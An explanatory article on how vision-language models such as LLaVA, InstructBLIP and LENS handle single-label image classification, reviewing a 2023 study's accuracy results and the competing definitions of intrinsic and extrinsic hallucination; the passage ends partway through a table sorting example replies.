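# Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination in vision-language models asked to classify images with a single label

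## What is asked of a model when it must give one label?

Image classification is the task of sorting pictures into categories such as "cat" or "truck". For decades researchers built separate programs for it, each with its own fixed set of categories. A vision-language model, such as LLaVA, Qwen3-VL or GPT-4o, is a more general program that takes an image and text and generates text in reply. A user can make it classify images by listing the permitted categories in the prompt (the class list) and asking for exactly one of them (the single-label instruction). Sometimes the reply still contains several categories, or description that nobody asked for. In 2023 researchers called the first failure intrinsic hallucination and the second extrinsic hallucination, borrowing both terms from research on text generation.

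*Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhai, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from CIFAR-100, a public collection of images in 100 classes. The image is a small colour photograph of a fish in an aquarium, and its correct class is "aquarium fish". The prompt asks what the object in the image is, adds "Please only answer a single object in", and then lists all 100 class names, from "apple" to "worm". A model could reply "aquarium fish", but one called InstructBLIP replied "a picture of a fish in a tank". A model could also list several class names, including the correct one. The paper reports a similar reply from a system called LENS. Given an image from CIFAR-10, a similar collection with 10 classes, LENS returned "airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse," and stopped after the comma.

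A program that expects one of 100 names can use only the first reply as it stands, although a person can make some use of all three.

### Classifiers that can only pick

In single-label classification, each image is assumed to have exactly one correct class from a fixed set, and the classifier must return one class. The assumption is a labelling convention that does not hold for every photograph. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 15 to 21% of the validation images in ImageNet-1k, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, contain objects from more than one class. The original labels still give each image a single class.

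A conventional classifier is a neural network that turns the image into a list of numbers, the feature vector h. Its last layer holds one weight vector w for each class, and the product of w and h is that class's score, z. A function called softmax converts the K scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

The classifier returns the class with the highest probability. If three classes have scores of 2.0, 1.9 and −1.0, their probabilities are about 0.51, 0.46 and 0.03. The classifier returns only the first class, so the answer doesn't show that the second was almost as probable.

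This is why a conventional classifier cannot produce the second or third reply about the fish. It outputs a number between 1 and K, which other software looks up in a file of names. No number stands for "apple and also aquarium fish" or for a sentence. The classifier can be wrong, and it must choose a label even when none fits. ImageNet-1k has no class for seagulls, so a picture of a seagull has to get some other label.

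A contrastive image-text model makes the same kind of choice, but it also uses the class names. The best-known example is CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce vectors in the same space. It trains on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs and learns to give true pairs a high cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way, and mismatched pairs a low one. To classify a picture, a researcher puts each class name into the template "A photo of a {label}." and encodes the K resulting texts. The cosine similarity between the image and each text, multiplied by a learned constant, replaces the score z in the formula above. The model then applies softmax and picks the label with the highest value, as before. The paper describes this as equivalent to an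 ordinary classifier whose last-layer weights come from the text encoder.

CLIP, too, always returns exactly one class from the list. Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) compared contrastive models like CLIP with vision-language models in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* A diagram in their conference slides shows how the answers differ in form. The contrastive model scores salmon at 0.83, catfish at 0.46 and tench at 0.84, so it answers "tench". The vision-language model's answer begins "This image shows a man holding a salmon".

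### How a vision-language model arrives at an answer

LLaVA is a convenient example because its design is simple. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built it from a vision encoder, an adapter and a language model. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, treats it as the minimal template.

The first component, the vision encoder, cuts the image into square patches and produces a feature vector for each. LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder. In a later version of LLaVA, the encoder takes a 336 × 336 pixel image and cuts it into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 vectors.

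The language model represents each token, which is a word or piece of a word, as an embedding, a vector of a fixed length. The adapter converts the image vectors to that length so that the language model can use them. In the first LLaVA, the adapter was a single matrix, W, and the converted vectors H were W times the encoder's output Z. Later versions use a small neural network instead.

The model then processes the converted vectors in one sequence with the embeddings of the prompt, which contains the question and the class list. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same arrangement in Qwen2.5-VL, where image vectors enter the language model's context just as word embeddings do.

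Last comes the language model, which generates the reply. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, tens of thousands of them, as the next token of the answer. The software picks one, usually the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, and appends it to the sequence. The model then computes a fresh set of probabilities for the token after that. This goes on until the chosen token is a special marker that means "stop", or until the reply reaches a length limit. For an answer of L tokens x_1 to x_L, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the steps:

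p(answer | image, prompt) = p(x_1 | image, prompt) × p(x_2 | image, prompt, x_1) × … × p(x_L | image, prompt, x_1, …, x_(L−1))

Newer models add to this design but keep its basic structure. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a vision encoder based on SigLIP 2 (another contrastive image-text model), an adapter that merges each two-by-two block of image vectors into one, and a language model. The model also feeds image features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of GPT-4o.

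This procedure does not restrict the reply to the class list. The list is part of the text that the model conditions on, so it can make the listed names much more probable, but it does not remove any other token from the vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues also observe that because generation is open-ended, the output may match none of the classes even when the prompt contains them all. The procedure does not restrict the reply to one name either. To output only "aquarium fish", the model has to generate the tokens of that name and then select the stop marker over every possible continuation. If it generates a comma instead, the reply is turning into a list. If its first token is "a", the reply is probably turning into a description. The model does not go back and delete what it has already generated.

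Zhai and colleagues remark in an appendix that each step of generation is itself a classification, with the preceding text as the input and the whole vocabulary as the set of classes. A vision-language model is therefore still guaranteed to give exactly one answer from a fixed set for each token, but not for the whole reply, which is a string of such choices with no fixed length. LLaVA contains half of a working single-label classifier, CLIP's image encoder, but lacks CLIP's text encoder and the comparison of the image with K names.

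What the model does with this freedom depends on its training, particularly instruction tuning, in which it trains on examples of requests and wanted replies. LLaVA was trained in two stages, which *Autoregressive Semantic Visual Reconstruction Helps VLMs Understand Better* (2025) describes as the general pattern. In the first, Liu and colleagues trained only the adapter, on 595,000 images with captions. In the second, they trained the adapter and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and replies: 58,000 from conversations about a picture, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 examples of more complex reasoning. A text-only version of GPT-4 had written these examples from captions and the positions of objects, without seeing the pictures. Such data also teach a style of reply. One sample question asks what type of vehicle is in the image, and the model answer begins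 "The image features a black sport utility vehicle (SUV)", although "SUV" would have been enough. The model also learns when to end its answer, because the stop marker is one of the tokens it learns to predict.

### Three ways of posing the task

Researchers who test vision-language models as classifiers pose the question in three ways, which differ in how much the prompt reveals about the possible answers.

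In the closed-world task, the prompt contains the class list. This is the closest equivalent to conventional classification, and it is the setting of the fish example. The wording of the prompt varies. Zhang and colleagues asked what type of object was in the photo and added "Choose one from", followed by the class names, which does not forbid answering in a full sentence. Kisel and colleagues used stricter prompts that allow only classes from the list and rule out explanations, confidence scores and extra text. One version also specifies "no separators or lists". A long class list may not fit in the prompt. In 2024, most publicly available vision-language models could process only about 4,000 tokens, too few for the 1,000 class names of ImageNet-1k. Kisel and colleagues included all 1,000 names in the prompt for four of the five models they tested, but the fifth, PaliGemma 2, could not process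 a prompt that long.

In the open-world task, the user asks what is in the image without listing options, and the model may name anything. In *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers*, Conti, Mancini and colleagues formally define a vision-language model as a function from an image and a text to a text. The input text includes a set of classes C in closed-world classification, while in open-world classification the model can draw on Y, the set of all concepts that language can name, of which C is a tiny part. "Open-world" here means only that the output is unconstrained. They warn that the term has an older meaning in computer vision, where it refers to a system that notices when an object belongs to no known class and then learns the new class.

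The multiple-choice task instead offers a handful of options. Kisel and colleagues used four, lettered A to D. One is correct and the other three are distractors, drawn either at random or from classes that are easy to confuse with the right one. The model must return a single letter. Earlier researchers used up to 26 options, one for each letter of the alphabet.

In all of these tasks the model generates text, so someone has to decide whether that text counts as the right class, and the scoring rule can change the result. Which answers break the instructions depends on the task. A name from outside the class list breaks them in the closed world but is normal in the open world. An extra name or an added description can break them in either, since an open-world prompt can also ask for one label and nothing else, as Kisel and colleagues' open-world prompt for GPT-4o does.

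### The datasets

Most of the examples in this subject come from five labelled image datasets. Zhai and colleagues used the first four in the table, and newer models are usually tested on the larger ImageNet-1k.

| Dataset | Contents | Classes | Image size in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70,000 handwritten digits, in grey | 10 | 28 × 28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 colour photographs of animals and vehicles | 10 | 32 × 32 |
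| CIFAR-100 | 60,000 colour photographs of animals, plants, people and objects | 100 | 32 × 32 |
| miniImagenet | 60,000 photographs from ImageNet | 100 | commonly reduced to 84 × 84 |
| ImageNet-1k | about 1.28 million training and 50,000 validation photographs | 1,000 | varies |

The first three contain very small pictures. *THE MNIST DATABASE*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, recommends its images to people who want to try out methods with little preparation. Idiap's *The MNIST Database of Handwritten Digits* says that each digit fits in a box of 20 by 20 pixels inside the frame. The photographs described in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, by Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton, are hardly bigger, at about a thousand pixels each. Vision encoders expect larger images, so software has to enlarge these before a vision-language model can process them.

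The class names deserve as much attention as the pictures. The makers of most such datasets labelled the images with numbers and treated the names as an afterthought, which did no harm while classifiers output numbers. ImageNet-1k has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and it has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses" whose pictures show the same thing. A conventional classifier can at least output a different number for each class, but a vision-language model has to distinguish them in words, and the reply "crane" fits two classes.

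## What did the 2023 study that named these failures do and find?

Zhai and colleagues came across extra labels and unwanted descriptions while testing whether a vision-language model still classifies images as well as the vision encoder inside it. They suspected it does not, because neural networks often lose skills they learned earlier when they train on new material, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. They showed the effect in a simple case by training an ordinary classifier on half of a dataset's classes and then on the other half. Its accuracy on the first half quickly fell to zero. Developers of vision-language models also take trained components and train them further, so similar losses seemed likely. The study appeared at a conference in January 2024 under a slightly different title, *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*.

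### The EMT procedure

The researchers called their test EMT, for "Evaluating MulTimodality". It has four steps:

1. Give the model an image from a labelled dataset.
2. Ask the model to classify the image, with the class list in the prompt, and collect the reply.
3. Have GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, decide whether the reply matches the correct label.
4. Report the share of replies that GPT-3.5 accepted as the model's accuracy.

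The CIFAR-10 prompt has the same wording as the CIFAR-100 prompt for the fish but ends with ten class names in alphabetical order: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The MNIST prompt asks for a number instead of an object.

In the third step, GPT-3.5 received the correct label and the model's reply, but not the image or the class list. It had to answer yes or no to this question: Is the "Prediction" correctly predicting the right "Label"? The question contains no rule for replies that name several classes or describe the picture.

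Zhai and colleagues ran EMT on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and miniImagenet, using a random 20% of the training images. They compared each vision-language model with the contrastive image-text model they had matched to its encoder. That contrastive model classified images in its usual way, by matching each image with the class names.

### Accuracy before any further training

The study covers four systems, two of them in two sizes. "7b" and "13b" mean that the language model has about 7 or 13 billion parameters. Otter is a vision-language model based on an earlier one, OpenFlamingo. The figures below are percentages, and each contrastive model is listed above the systems the researchers compared with it.

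| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImagenet | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CLIP ViT-L-14** | 95.39 | 76.04 | 78.92 | 77.36 |
| LLaVA-7b | 56.71 | 34.53 | 14.12 | 56.96 |
| LLaVA-13b | 67.67 | 44.79 | 30.11 | 53.84 |
| Otter | 78.11 | 57.63 | 14.94 | 49.59 |
| **OpenCLIP ViT-H-14** | 88.17 | 85.09 | 85.84 | 73.75 |
| LENS | 12.97 | 0.03 | 7.08 | 22.84 |
| **OpenCLIP ViT-g-14** | 89.72 | 78.86 | 83.84 | 63.67 |
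| InstructBLIP-7b | 94.95 | 17.00 | 12.76 | 45.12 |
| InstructBLIP-13b | 88.72 | 17.70 | 14.82 | 37.49 |
| Random guessing | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

In 23 of the 24 comparisons, the system that generates text did worse than the contrastive model, often by a wide margin. For example, LLaVA-7b scored 56.71% on CIFAR-10, while CLIP scored 95.39%. The one exception was InstructBLIP-7b on CIFAR-10, which scored 94.95% against the contrastive model's 89.72%, but on CIFAR-100 it scored 17.00% against 78.86%. A larger language model did not reliably help. LLaVA-13b beat LLaVA-7b on three of the four datasets, but InstructBLIP-13b did worse than InstructBLIP-7b on two.

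Otter's accuracy dropped from 57.63% on CIFAR-100 to 14.94% on miniImagenet, although CLIP scored slightly higher on miniImagenet. Both datasets have 100 classes, so the number of options can't explain the drop. The class names may explain it, because many of those in miniImagenet are very specific, such as "African hunting dog", "Ibizan hound" and "yawl". CLIP only has to match the image more closely to "African hunting dog" than to 99 other names. A model that generates text may reply "dog", and Zhai and colleagues say it is hard to decide whether that answer is correct. Some of the accuracy lost on miniImagenet could therefore come from how precisely the models name things.

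The exception for InstructBLIP is doubtful, because the baseline it beats is probably too low and comes from a different encoder. *InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) states that the model's image encoder comes from a project called EVA. The OpenCLIP model in the table has a similar name and design, but other researchers trained it separately. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), by OpenCLIP's developers, reports much higher accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 97.05% for a ViT-g/14 model and 97.42% for ViT-H/14, compared with 89.72% and 88.17% in the 2023 study. The two ViT-g/14 models may be different versions. But for ViT-H/14, the two studies agree to within a point on MNIST and CIFAR-100, so something about the CIFAR-10 test itself probably lowered the baseline. InstructBLIP-7b would also have scored below a baseline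 of 97%.

None of this changes the main result, since LLaVA and Otter trailed CLIP by wide margins on every dataset. It is less clear that "forgetting" is the right name for it. The vision encoders in LLaVA and InstructBLIP are frozen, meaning that developers did not change them during training, so the encoders can't have forgotten anything. Zhang and colleagues later found that such models still contain the information needed for classification but can use it only after enough training on the classes in question. The models were more accurate on classes that had appeared more often in their training data. This fits a remark by Zhai and colleagues that the models they tested had not trained on these four classification tasks. It suggests that the models had never learned to name many of the classes, rather than that they had learned and then forgotten them.

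### The three kinds of failure

Zhai and colleagues then read the replies and identified three problems that lowered accuracy. They illustrated each with one example in the main text. The correct labels are also on their project website.

| Problem | Dataset and correct label | Model | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect prediction | MNIST, "0" | LLaVA-7b | "The number in the image is 8:" |
| Intrinsic hallucination | CIFAR-10, "horse" | LENS | "airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse," |
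| Extrinsic hallucination | CIFAR-100, "aquarium fish" | InstructBLIP-7b | "a picture of a fish in a tank" |

An ordinary classifier can also mistake a 0 for an 8, but it can't produce the other two kinds of reply. The researchers named those two with terms from a survey of text generation by Ji and colleagues. In the survey, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source material, and an extrinsic hallucination has no verifiable connection to it.

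The LENS reply copies the class list in order, leaving out only the last two names, "ship" and "truck". Zhai and colleagues classed it as intrinsic because the prompt had explicitly asked for a single object. The reply ends with the correct class, "horse", followed by a comma. The comma makes it more likely that the reply was cut off by a length limit before "ship" than that it stopped because it had reached the right answer, though a single example can't settle this.

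The researchers wrote that the reply about the fish partly includes the label, but adds details that are hard to verify and that the prompt had not requested. An appendix has five more replies from InstructBLIP-7b, all caption-style descriptions of miniImagenet pictures. The model described two pictures of street signs as "a street sign for st. catherine's street" and "a blue street sign says arkansas on it". Its caption for a coral reef mentions seaweed in the foreground. These three replies contain the correct class name word for word, and the paper doesn't give GPT-3.5's verdict on them.

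The strangest of the five replies describes a picture of an African hunting dog as a dog in front of a forest "with a sign that says walker hound". Walker hound is another of the 100 classes listed in the prompt, and the model seems to have taken the name from there and included it in the description as writing on a sign.

InstructBLIP's developers, Dai and colleagues, used a different method for classification and multiple-choice questions. They restricted the output to a list of candidate answers, calculated the model's probability for each one, and took the most probable. With that method, InstructBLIP's answer for the fish would have been one of the 100 names. They did not report results on any of the four datasets in EMT, so there is no figure to compare with the 17.00%.

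The rest of the 2023 study is about training LLaVA further on one dataset at a time, which produced new mixed answers such as "The airplane is 8."

### Why LENS did so badly

LENS scored 0.03% on CIFAR-100. If the test used 10,000 images, which is 20% of the training set, LENS was right about three times. Guessing at random from the list, or always giving the same name from it, would have been right about 100 times. LENS could score that low only if its answers were almost never usable.

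Zhai and colleagues suggested that LENS did poorly because its language model, Flan-T5, was less powerful than LLaMA, which the other three systems used. Results from LENS's developers make this hard to accept as the main reason. In *Towards Language Models That Can See*, Berrios, Mittal and colleagues (2023) tested LENS on CIFAR-10 with two sizes of Flan-T5 and two vision encoders, and got between 94.9% and 95.7%, compared with 12.97% in EMT. They also found no direct relationship between the language model's size and classification accuracy. They did not test CIFAR-100, but with the larger Flan-T5 and the ViT-H/14 encoder, LENS reached 92.1% on a dataset of 101 kinds of food and 73.1% on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k.

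The difference probably comes from what the language model had to do. LENS uses existing vision models to describe the image in words, then passes that text to a frozen language model, Flan-T5, which never receives image vectors. Unlike the other systems in the study, LENS involved no new training to connect images with language.

For classification, Berrios and colleagues began that text with the word "Tag:" and the dataset class name that CLIP had picked as the best match for the image. The next line listed some visual attributes, also picked by CLIP. Then came the question, and finally the words "Short Answer:". CLIP had already classified the image before Flan-T5 received the prompt, so Flan-T5 could get the right answer by copying the tag. Their figures support this reading. With the ViT-H/14 encoder, CLIP alone got 95.6% on CIFAR-10, LENS with only the tag also got 95.6%, and LENS with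 tag and attributes got 95.7%. They had also set the software to favour short answers.

So the 95% mostly measures CLIP's performance, and it is little evidence of whether Flan-T5 can pick a class from a long list. Zhai and colleagues put the class list into the question, but they did not state which tags, attributes or captions Flan-T5 also received. They did not release their code, so other researchers can't easily find out.

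LENS's replies on CIFAR-100 suggest that little or no information about the images was reaching its answers. An appendix shows LENS answering "bird" to pictures of an orchid, a dolphin, a mushroom, a girl and a boy. "Bird" isn't a CIFAR-100 class, although it is one of the ten in CIFAR-10. A system that answered "bird" to everything would score 0% on CIFAR-100 and 10% on CIFAR-10, close to LENS's actual scores.

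One possible cause is the length of the prompt. In the blog post *Vision Augmented Language Models*, Berrios lists "forgetting" among the known failures of LENS, explaining that the language model can process only a limited amount of text and that the tags for a single image already take up much of it. A list of 100 class names takes up more. LENS puts the description of the image first and the question last, so software that shortens the prompt by cutting off its beginning would remove the description and leave the question. This is speculation, and a mistake in the set-up could have had the same effect.

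LENS is therefore weak evidence for the study's argument. Nobody tuned it, so its results can't show that tuning makes a model forget. It also produced the only example of intrinsic hallucination in the main text, but it was probably not working as its developers intended at the time.

### How much accuracy each failure cost

Zhai and colleagues gave examples of the three problems but did not count them. The accuracy table gives only the total share of replies that GPT-3.5 accepted, so it does not show how many of the rejected replies were wrong labels, lists or descriptions, or how many were correct replies that GPT-3.5 rejected by mistake.

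The main text and appendix contain 23 replies from models that the researchers had not trained further. Only one, the LENS reply about the horse, lists several classes. Six are captions from InstructBLIP. Most of the others name a single thing, though not always the right one. LLaVA-7b, for example, called an airplane a frog. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate problems, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common each problem was. Still, the examples give no reason to think that listing several labels often lowered accuracy in models other than LENS.

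The missing count matters a great deal for InstructBLIP, because GPT-3.5 rejected 83% of InstructBLIP-7b's replies on CIFAR-100. If most of those replies resembled "a picture of a fish in a tank", the model recognised many of the objects but didn't use the required names. If most named the wrong object, it didn't recognise what was in the pictures. The published figures are compatible with both explanations, though the very high score on CIFAR-10 slightly favours the first. The pictures in both datasets are the same size, but a caption about a horse will normally contain the word "horse", whereas a caption about an aquarium fish may well not contain "aquarium fish".

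Later tests indirectly suggest how much of the gap remains when the form of the answer matters less. *Revisiting MLLMs* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) turned ImageNet into multiple-choice questions with 26 options and asked for only a letter, which leaves little room for lists or captions. LLaVA-1.5, a successor of the LLaVA in the 2023 study, scored 76.3%, while CLIP scored 96.3% choosing from the same options. So at least for this version of LLaVA, a large part of the gap did not come from extra labels or descriptions. Qwen2-VL, a newer model, scored 97.4%, about the same as the best contrastive models.

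Choosing among 26 options is much easier than choosing among 1,000, and on the harder task Qwen3-VL still trailed a SigLIP 2 model in 2026. Kisel and colleagues let Qwen3-VL name the object freely, then replaced its answer with the closest ImageNet class name so that extra words did not automatically make the answer wrong. With the original labels, Qwen3-VL scored 68.7% and SigLIP 2 scored 83.3%. After the researchers corrected the labels, the scores were 76.7% and 86.8%. Label errors therefore accounted for about 4.5 points of the original 14.6-point gap.

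## How are intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations told apart in a classification answer?

The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" came to image classification from research on automatic summarization, where a reader can check each phrase of a summary against the source article. A classification answer can be compared with either the image or the prompt, and the meaning of the two terms depends on which one the reader uses.

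### Summaries and captions

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied programs that compress a BBC news article into one sentence. They counted any part of a summary that the article did not support as a hallucination, but exempted paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the article. They split hallucinations by where the material came from. Intrinsic hallucinations misrepresent terms or ideas from the article, while extrinsic hallucinations add material that is not in it.

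One news article reported that Zac Goldsmith, a British politician, had just won his party's vote to stand for mayor of London. One summarization program called him a "former London mayoral candidate", which is an intrinsic hallucination because it recombines ideas from the article into a claim the article does not confirm. Another renamed him Nigel, which is extrinsic because that name does not appear in the article. A third dated the election to 2016, which is also extrinsic, even though the date is correct.

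An "extrinsic" hallucination could originally be true. Maynez and colleagues took 500 articles with five summaries each, four by programs and one by a journalist, and had three annotators judge every summary. All three agreed that some material was extrinsic in 73.1% of the journalists' summaries, compared with 63.3% to 71.5% for the programs. The journalists presumably knew things that the rest of the article left out, but more than 90% of the programs' extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Intrinsic hallucinations were rarer, appearing in 16.9% to 19.9% of the programs' summaries and 7.4% of the journalists'.

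Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, kept the two terms but changed their definitions. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one can be neither supported nor contradicted by it. If an article reports that US regulators approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary that gives the year as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic one. Under these definitions, the 2020 example of an intrinsic hallucination would probably be extrinsic, because the article about Goldsmith neither confirmed nor ruled out that he was a former candidate.

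According to the survey, the "source" also differs from task to task. It is the article for a summary, a table of figures for a program that writes match reports, and the earlier conversation or a set of reference sentences for a chatbot. For image captions, it is the picture. The survey gives the example of a photograph of a chest of drawers. A caption that puts a mirror or a football on top of the chest is intrinsic, because the photograph shows that neither is there. A caption that mentions letters inside the drawers, or a fan on the roof, is extrinsic, because the photograph doesn't show whether they are there. A detail that is plainly visible in the photograph is not a hallucination.

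### Later definitions

The meanings drifted further after 2022. *HELPD* (Yuan, Qin and colleagues, 2024), a paper on reducing hallucination in vision-language models, describes extrinsic hallucination as added content that does not exist, such as objects absent from the image. By this definition the football on the chest is extrinsic, although Ji and colleagues use it as an example of intrinsic hallucination. It is unclear how to classify the letters in the drawers, since nobody knows whether they exist.

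*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead widens the intrinsic category, even though Ji also led the 2022 survey. The paper is about language models that answer from memory, often with no document to be faithful to. It defines an extrinsic hallucination as one that is inconsistent with the model's training data, such as a description of the novels in a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the input or makes a claim the input doesn't support, so the letters in the drawers would count as intrinsic.

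Under this definition, a true reply can still be an intrinsic hallucination. Bang and colleagues imagine a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. A model that has to answer from the document and replies "Paris" has produced an intrinsic hallucination, even though the Olympics were in Paris. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) used this definition in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, so they counted true statements as intrinsic hallucinations when the supplied text did not support them. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) likewise extends "intrinsic" to output that "contradicts or oversteps" the input. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) combines the old and new meanings of "extrinsic" in a single sentence, as if they were the same.

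*Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) mostly follows the 2022 survey, but in one sentence it defines extrinsic hallucination as information missing from the "ground truth", which usually means the reference answer. This variant happens to suit image classification, where the reference answer is a bare class name. If that name is "aquarium fish", any further description would be extrinsic, even if it were true of the picture. Zhai and colleagues used the term in a similar way in 2023, although they quoted the survey's definition.

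Many researchers who work on images sort hallucinations in other ways. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts them by whether the model got wrong the category of an object, one of its attributes, or a relation between objects. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026), which describes a competition in detecting hallucinations, uses categories such as invention, mischaracterization and misread text. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) instructs its judge model to count only information that contradicts the image, so a true but unrequested detail is not a hallucination. Under all three schemes, the reader compares the reply with the image and does not consider the wording of the request.

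### A source in two parts

Zhai and colleagues applied the survey's definitions to classification without stating what the source was, and their reasons for the two verdicts show that they had more than one source in mind. They objected to the LENS list because it broke the request for a single object, which makes the instruction the source. They objected to the fish caption partly because its details were hard to verify, which concerns evidence about the picture, and partly because nobody had requested those details, which again concerns the instruction.

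The image and the instruction are different sorts of thing, and a reply cannot "contradict" both in the same sense. A formal version of the definitions makes the difference visible. Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, writes I(x) for the set of factual assertions in the input x, and O(y) for the set of assertions in the output y. In substance, the two definitions are:

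- Intrinsic: some assertion p in O(y) is logically incompatible with I(x).
- Extrinsic: some assertion q in O(y) does not follow from I(x).

If the input places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, a summary that places it in Rome contains an intrinsic hallucination. If the input is an article about Paris, a summary that says the city has Europe's largest rainforest contains an extrinsic one. The second condition also covers every case of the first, because a statement that contradicts the input cannot follow from it (unless the input contradicts itself). To keep the categories separate, the second condition must also require q to be compatible with I(x).

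An image fits this scheme fairly easily, with I(x) as the set of things a person could establish by looking at it. The instruction "Please only answer a single object" does not fit, because it asserts nothing, and no statement can logically contradict a request. Ji and colleagues discuss one task in which the source resembles a command. It orders a hotel booking system to tell the user that the name is Pickwick Hotel and the price range is moderate. A reply that puts the hotel in a high price range is an intrinsic hallucination, and one that adds "in san diego" is extrinsic. That order states facts that a reply can contradict, but the single-label instruction gives no facts about the picture beyond a hint that its main object belongs to one of the listed classes.

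The instruction requires the reply to consist of exactly one name from the class list, so a reply can contradict the instruction only by failing this requirement. Whether such a failure counts as a hallucination is a separate question. Sorting a reply takes two comparisons. The first is with the instruction, to see whether the reply meets the requirement, and the second is with the image, to see whether each claim in the reply is true, false or impossible to settle.

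A list of labels always violates the instruction to give a single label, but whether it also contradicts the image depends on the picture and on how one reads the list. The LENS reply lists eight names for a photograph of a horse. Seven of them are false claims if the list is an inventory of the picture, but the reply claims nothing false if it means "one of these", since the right answer is among them. Even an inventory can be entirely true when the photograph shows more than one object, as when the reply is "dog, truck" and a dog is sitting beside a truck.

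In *Defining and Quantifying Visual Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, Rawte, Mishra and colleagues (2025) discuss a caption that names six animals in a collage, including a giraffe, a tiger and a monkey. They class it as a hallucination, under the heading "VLM as Classifier", because the collage contains none of those three. The caption looks much like the LENS reply, but a caption can correctly name several animals if the picture shows them all.

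Any added description also violates the instruction, whether it is true, false or uncheckable. Gumaan observes that tolerance for additions depends on the task. Translation and faithful summarization allow no additions without a basis in the input, while open-ended conversation allows many. Single-label classification is stricter than all of these because it rules out even additions that the image supports.

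In the 2023 study, the two terms refer to two ways a reply can fail to follow the instruction. It can give too many class names, or it can give words other than a class name. Either term can apply whether or not the reply is true of the image.

The 2023 examples fit the 2020 definitions of Maynez and colleagues better than the definitions Zhai and colleagues quoted. LENS's reply consisted entirely of words from the prompt, misused, so it is intrinsic under the 2020 definition if the prompt is the source. InstructBLIP's caption about the fish used other words instead of the class list, so it is extrinsic. Zhai and colleagues do not make this argument, so the fit may be a coincidence.

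### Sorting a reply

Four questions are enough to tell the cases apart. Before asking them, the sorter removes punctuation and any words that only repeat the prompt, such as "The object in the image is".

1. Does the reply give exactly one name as its answer?
2. Is that name on the class list?
3. Does any part of the reply conflict with the image?
4. If the reply adds a description, or puts one in place of the name, can someone check that part against the image?

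Questions 1 and 2 check the reply against the instruction, and questions 3 and 4 check it against the image. A reply that gives one listed name and nothing else is correct if the name fits the image and a plain error if it does not. Under the 2023 study's definitions, a reply that gives several class names is an intrinsic hallucination, whatever the image shows, and a reply that contains a description is an extrinsic one. The answers to questions 3 and 4 show whether the description is true, false or uncheckable. A single name from outside the list, with nothing added, is an out-of-prompt prediction. The 2023 study has no separate category for such predictions, though LENS made one when it answered "bird" to a picture of an orchid.

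In question 3, the dataset's label can replace the image for checking the main object. Added details have to be checked against the image itself, because the label cannot confirm them or rule them out.

The table applies the four questions to ten replies that Zhai and colleagues published. They sorted only the LENS list and the fish caption, so the other entries under "2023 usage" come from applying the questions. The last column shows how each reply is classified under Ji and colleagues' definitions for captions, with the image as the only source.

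| Reply | Correct label | One listed name? | Conflict with the image? | Added part | 2023 usage | Ji and colleagues, image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Number 4." | 4 | Yes | No | None | Correct | No hallucination |
| "The object in the image is a frog." | airplane | Yes | Yes | None | Plain error | Intrinsic |
| "airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse," | horse | No, eight | Yes, if read as an inventory | None | Intrinsic | Intrinsic, if read as an inventory |
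| "The object in the image is a large black bird." | bird | Yes | Not in the name | Colour is checkable, size hardly | Extrinsic | Extrinsic for "large"; "black" depends on the photo |
| "The object is a letter." | 2 | No, none | Yes | Description replaces the name | Extrinsic | Intrinsic |
| "a picture of a fish in a tank" | aquarium fish | No, "fish" is not listed | No | Tank, checkable | Extrinsic | No hallucination if the tank is visible |
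| "a blue street sign says arkansas on it" | street sign | Yes | Not in the name | Colour and lettering, checkable | Extrinsic | None if accurate, intrinsic if not |
| "a close up of a tree branch with a ladybug on it" | harvestman | Yes, "ladybug" | Yes | Branch, checkable | Plain error and extrinsic | Intrinsic |
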